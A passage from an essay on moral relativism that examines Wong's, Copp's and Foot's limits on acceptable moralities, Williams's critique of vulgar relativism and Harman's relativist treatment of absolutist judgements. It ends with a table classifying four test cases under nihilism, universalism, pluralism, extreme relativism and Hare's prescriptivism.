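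Wong derives several limits on morality from this. People are partly selfish, so an adequate morality must include a norm of returning good for good, which reduces the strain on those who cooperate. People will also go on disagreeing about values, so an adequate morality must include what he calls accommodation, a willingness to maintain constructive relationships with people whose values one seriously disputes. A nation of zealous conquerors could have its facts right and reason perfectly and still have an inadequate morality.

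Wong bars people from using falsehoods to justify putting someone's interests below those of others, though he does not bar moralities from relying on false beliefs in general. His examples are claims that some races are naturally inferior or that women naturally lack certain abilities. He argues that morality developed as a largely voluntary way of cooperating, and that people do not cooperate voluntarily if others have deceived them.

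Wong's limit excludes the morality that keeps women out of public life. It probably excludes the witch-hunters' morality too, since they sacrifice the accused woman's interests to a false belief, although Wong's examples concern the standing of whole groups. It does not exclude the morality of the oracle's follower, whose belief about the oracle puts nobody's interests below anyone else's. It therefore handles that case better than a rule that excludes every morality containing a false belief.

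Universalists can object that the limits are too weak. As Sturgeon reads Wong's early work, a morality that ignores outsiders is inadequate if the outsiders can cause trouble, but there is no objective way to fault it if they cannot fight back. The later limit on falsehood helps if insiders defend their conduct by claiming that outsiders are inferior, but not if they say frankly that they don't care about outsiders, since that deceives nobody. Universalists can also reply that one correct morality could give different results in different places. According to a review of his 2006 book *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wong answers that moralities differ partly in their contingent rankings of values, and not only in the circumstances in which people apply shared principles.

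Relativists can object that the limits depend on a picture of human nature that not everyone shares. Wong thinks morality must make room for self-interest because it is such a deep part of human nature. The same review contrasts this with Mahayana Buddhism, which teaches that everyone can overcome self-interest completely, because meditation reveals that people are not really separate selves. Wong could reply that few people manage this and that a morality has to work for everyone else. But a Buddhist may think such a morality demands too little, and biology and psychology do not obviously settle the dispute.

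The review also discusses Confucian families in the United States who reject some of the individualistic values around them. If a group's accepted norms help to determine what is true for its members, the families seem to be mistaken as Americans and correct as Confucians. In the interview, Wong denies that people are subject to a morality just because they belong to a group, and says that each person's moral concepts may reflect several traditions. This view can account for the families, but it comes close to giving each individual a separate moral truth, which, according to the review, Wong wants to avoid.

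The comparison with bridges has its own weakness. A suspension bridge and an arch bridge do not contradict each other, whereas the two families in the third case do if each says that the other acts wrongly. LaFollette's comparison with languages has the same weakness. He points out that many grammars would let people communicate and that none is uniquely right, but that it does not follow that any string of words will do. However, speaking French does not imply that English speakers are wrong. Both comparisons explain why there could be several workable moralities, within limits, but not how two moralities can both be correct while their followers condemn each other.

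Wong's limits might also seem to give nobody a reason to obey them, since they only set out how to achieve cooperation if people want it. In *Naturalizing Ethics*, Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong accept that morality depends on human aims in this way, but answer that these aims belong to human nature in general, so a person cannot escape them merely by lacking the wish to cooperate. A follower of Kant will still ask why someone who lacks the wish should care that most people have it.

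### Copp's needs and Foot's limits

On David Copp's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, an act is wrong for a society if it violates the moral code that the society would be rationally required to choose. The choice depends partly on the society's non-moral values, which vary, and partly on its basic needs, which Copp thinks are the same everywhere. Every society needs to maintain its population and its system of cooperation from one generation to the next. Copp gives these needs the most weight, so he expects justified codes to be very similar. For example, they would all help people meet their needs for physical survival, self-respect and friendship.

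On this theory, how we classify the witch-hunters depends on whether a rational choice must be based on the facts or may be based on a society's beliefs. The facts give a society no reason to permit the executions, but its beliefs may give it a very good one, since curses that killed would threaten its population.

A universalist can say that the duty to meet these needs is the one correct morality and that Copp leaves only the details to each society. She can also ask why a society's needs should settle what is right, since a society might meet them in ways that harm people outside it. A relativist will doubt that needs outweigh values so heavily. A celibate religious community might prefer dying out to giving up celibacy, and it is not obvious that reason requires otherwise.

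Philippa Foot found limits both in the concept of morality and in human nature. The conceptual limit determines which codes count as moralities. *Is Moral a Dirty Word* reports that Hare took a person's moral principles to be simply the universal principles he acts on, and that Foot's counterexample was the principle of not treading on the lines of the pavement. Someone might follow that principle everywhere and expect others to follow it, but it would be strange to call it moral. If Foot is right, some codes that look like extra moralities are not moralities, and an extreme relativist need not accept them.

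Human nature limits which moralities can be correct. Foot argued that features common to all human beings restrict what a good life could be, and that some moral judgements are therefore true for everyone, such as that the Nazi attempt to exterminate the Jews was wrong. She thought that other disagreements might have no rational solution. In those cases a judgement could be true by one society's standards and false by another's, as with judgements of beauty. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) summarises her reply to Walter Stace, who had said that relativists must think the very same act could be right in one country and wrong in another. Foot denied this, using the example of a person who was good-looking by ancient Mexican standards. On arriving here, she would still be good-looking by those standards, though perhaps not by ours.

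Foot did not claim that any such cases exist. As Sturgeon points out, she declined to endorse relativism because she thought it too early to say how many moral disputes people can settle.

Universalists can use her caution against the relativist part of her view, since a better understanding of human nature might settle a dispute that looks hopeless. Where human nature leaves two practices open, they can again say that a single morality permits both. Relativists can say that human nature limits very little. All humans have bodily appetites, for example, but moralities have recommended everything from asceticism to indulgence. The example of the Nazis is hard for relativists to answer, but it shows only that human nature excludes the extremes, and most moral disagreement is about less extreme views.

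Sturgeon points out an alternative to the view that two corrected moralities are both right. If well-informed and careful people would disagree permanently about some issue, we could say that there is no moral truth about it, rather than that each side's view is true by its own standards. Sturgeon found that relativists had given this option little more than passing attention. It allows that "cruelty is wrong" might be true for everyone while neither family's ranking is true or false. It is best classified as universalism with gaps, because it differs from nihilism in holding that some moral views are true, and from pluralism in holding that no two conflicting views are. The pluralist's best answer is perhaps that a daughter deciding whether to leave her sick father needs guidance, and that her family's own ranking can provide it even if there is no universal truth about what she should do.

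### Relativism that rests on a muddle

Theories about morality can be mistaken in the same ways as moralities. In *Interlude*, a chapter of a 1972 book, Bernard Williams attacks a theory he calls vulgar relativism, which consists of three claims.

1. "Right" can only mean "right for a given society".
2. What is right for a society is whatever serves its functioning.
3. So it is wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another.

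The conclusion uses "wrong" in a sense that the opening claim rules out, since it applies to people in every society. Williams illustrates this shift in meaning with human sacrifice among the Ashanti of West Africa. The relativist begins by saying that the sacrifices were right for the Ashanti and ends by saying that they were right, so that outsiders had no business interfering. But on his theory he can say only that leaving the Ashanti alone was good for the outsiders' own society, a different claim that Williams thought very doubtful.

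The claim about functioning has problems too, because it is unclear what it takes for a society to survive. If we define a society by its values, it trivially cannot survive losing them. If we define it as a group of people and their descendants, it often can. Williams remarks that some Welsh nationalists suggested that forgetting the Welsh language would be literally lethal. Copp avoids the trivial version, because a population and a system of cooperation can outlast many of a society's values.

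A confused theorist is easiest to classify when only the argument is confused. Suppose a student concludes, simply because customs differ, that no single morality is correct. The argument is bad, but the conclusion is clear, and it makes the student a metaethical relativist. We should classify the student by the content of the view, just as we say that the oracle's follower believes in honesty whatever his reason. Other people hold the same view for better reasons, and refuting the student's argument does not refute theirs.

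The vulgar relativist's view is itself confused. He starts by accepting every society's code, then concludes that a moral principle, the ban on interference, binds every society. We can only ask him which claim he would give up. If he gives up the ban, he is an extreme relativist and has to accept that a society of conquerors acts rightly by its own standards. If he keeps the ban as a truth for everyone, he is a universalist who accepts one universal moral rule and leaves the rest to custom. If he will give up neither, his view is inconsistent, and either label would misdescribe it.

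Williams gives him some reason to drop the ban. Cortez's soldiers were horrified when they came upon the Aztecs' sacrificial temples. Williams thought it absurd to dismiss their horror as narrow-mindedness, since it suggested that they saw the Aztecs as human beings, though their own conduct often did not. The objection that the Spaniards had no right to be in Mexico fails, because a burglar who finds the owner of the house trying to murder someone is not obliged to let the murder happen just because he is trespassing. Williams did not deny that outsiders have often interfered brutally and without understanding, but he argued that the nature of morality alone cannot show that they must never interfere.

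Some philosophers suspect that every form of moral relativism is muddled. Paul Boghossian, a philosopher at New York University, has argued in a lecture that moral relativism is very hard to make coherent. He does not rely on the standard objection that relativism refutes itself, which works against the claim that all truth is relative but not against a claim about morality alone. Even if he is right, the label "relativist" would still be useful for describing what someone believes, just as we can say that someone thinks he can trisect every angle with a ruler and compass, although nobody can.

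People may also be relativists or universalists without knowing it. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman describes a test that he based on class discussions. He asks whether it would be wrong for invulnerable Martians to harm us if they cared nothing for human beings and had no reason of any kind not to harm us. Some students say no, which suggests relativism. Others say yes and insist, when pressed, that the Martians must have a moral reason after all, which suggests universalism. A third group says yes at first, then remembers that the Martians have no reasons and withdraws the answer. Harman is inclined to think that only relativists would do this. But a universalist who thought that wrongness always provides reasons could also withdraw the answer, since harming us could not be wrong if the Martians had no reason to avoid it. The test depends on Harman's assumption about morality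 and reasons, and a student who is unsure about that assumption may simply be deferring to the teacher.

### Whether an absolutist's judgements are all false

Harman uses "absolutist" to mean someone who thinks that one set of moral demands applies to everyone, which here is the same as a universalist. Suppose he is right that nothing is wrong except in relation to some moral framework. An absolutist who says "slavery is wrong" seems to mean that it is wrong without qualification. If so, everything she says about right and wrong might be false, and a relativist would have to be an error theorist about most people's moral views.

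Harman thinks not, and like Stojanovic he draws a comparison with motion, which is always relative to something else. Most people who say a train is moving have never thought about this, but they are responding to its motion relative to the ground. It would be silly to call them all mistaken, and their judgements are true if they get the relative motion right. Harman thinks that absolutists similarly respond to what is right or wrong relative to a framework that is salient to them, whether they realise it or not, and that we should call their judgements true when they get that right.

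Harman discusses an objection from a critic, Riva, who compares absolutists to a party guest who says that the man drinking the martini is a philosopher. The man is a philosopher, but his glass contains water, so the guest's remark is not strictly true, though it would be misleading to call it false. Riva suggests that all of an absolutist's judgements may likewise be untrue, and that it is merely misleading to say so. Harman replies that absolutists' judgements are never correct without qualification but are sometimes correct relative to the speaker's framework. He and Riva could agree on this and differ only over which of these two properties should be called "truth".

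A relativist who calls the judgements of two opposed absolutists true also risks self-contradiction. Harman answers that when a claim is relative, we cannot always assert it ourselves, even if it is true when someone else says it. If an observer on Saturn says that Harman is moving, he can call her remark true without concluding that he is moving, because he judges his own motion relative to the earth.

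The comparison with judgements about motion is persuasive for the many moral judgements that people make without thinking about other moralities. It is weaker when an absolutist means to contradict someone. A man who learns some physics will readily agree that he only meant the train was moving relative to the ground, but an absolutist who learns about other moral frameworks will probably not agree that she only meant slavery was wrong relative to hers. She meant that the slave trader was mistaken, and a relativist who calls her judgement true leaves out that part of it. He may have to say that she is in error on this point, even if he calls the rest of what she says true.

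A mistaken theory about morality should not be enough to remove a morality from the count. If it were, a relativist would remove every morality whose followers think it binds everyone, which would leave very few, and a universalist would remove the moralities of relativists. The count would then be no use for comparing the two sides. If we instead count every morality and give reasons for how we classify each one, a relativist can accept an absolutist's moral views and record her theory about them as a mistake.

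### The four cases

The verdicts in the table depend on taking the universalist and the pluralist to accept moralities that forbid killing harmless people and require honesty, as nearly all universalists and pluralists do. They also depend on taking the extreme relativist to accept every set of basic standards, though she can still say that people have misapplied their own. The verdicts for Hare avoid the word "mistaken" because he does not call prescriptions false in any full sense.

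If the oracle follower's only basic standard is to obey genuine oracles, then his own morality did not require honesty. The extreme relativist judges him by that morality, and so has to say that his view was wrong. Everyone else in the table who believes in correct moral views can say that he was right by luck.

| Position | Witches: "we may execute them" | Promise-breaker: "others must keep promises, but I need not" | Two families: parents first or freedom first | Oracle: "honesty is required" |
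| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nihilism | Not correct, because no moral view is. The belief in curses is a separate error. | Not correct, because neither half of the view is. | Neither is correct, because no ranking is. | Not correct, because nothing is morally required. The oracle was also a fraud. |
| Universalism | Mistaken, because the correct morality forbids killing harmless people and curses do not kill. | Mistaken, because the correct morality binds him as it binds others in like circumstances. | At least one is mistaken if each ranking is meant for everyone. Both may be, if the correct morality permits either way of life. | Correct, because the correct morality requires honesty. The reason is bad. |
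| Pluralism | Mistaken, because no acceptable morality permits killing harmless people. | Mistaken, because no acceptable morality lets him take the benefits of other people's promises and give nothing back. | Both can be correct, because neither rests on an error and both fall within the limits. | Correct, because every acceptable morality requires honesty. The reason is bad. |
| Extreme relativism | Mistaken by the community's own standard if that standard is to execute murderers. Correct if the standard is to execute anyone it suspects. | Mistaken if his own standards treat like cases alike. Correct if his exemption is itself a basic standard. | Both are correct, because every basic standard is. | Mistaken by his own standards if they require only obedience to genuine oracles. Correct by any standards that require honesty for another reason. |
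| Hare's prescriptivism | Ill informed, because an executioner who learned that curses do not kill would have no reason to prescribe the hanging. | Inconsistent, because "ought" commits him to the same prescription for himself. | On the 1963 argument both can stand, if each family accepts its principle in every position. On the 1981 argument the one that better satisfies everyone's preferences wins. | Acceptable if he would still prescribe honesty for everyone after learning of the fraud. His present reason is ill informed. |
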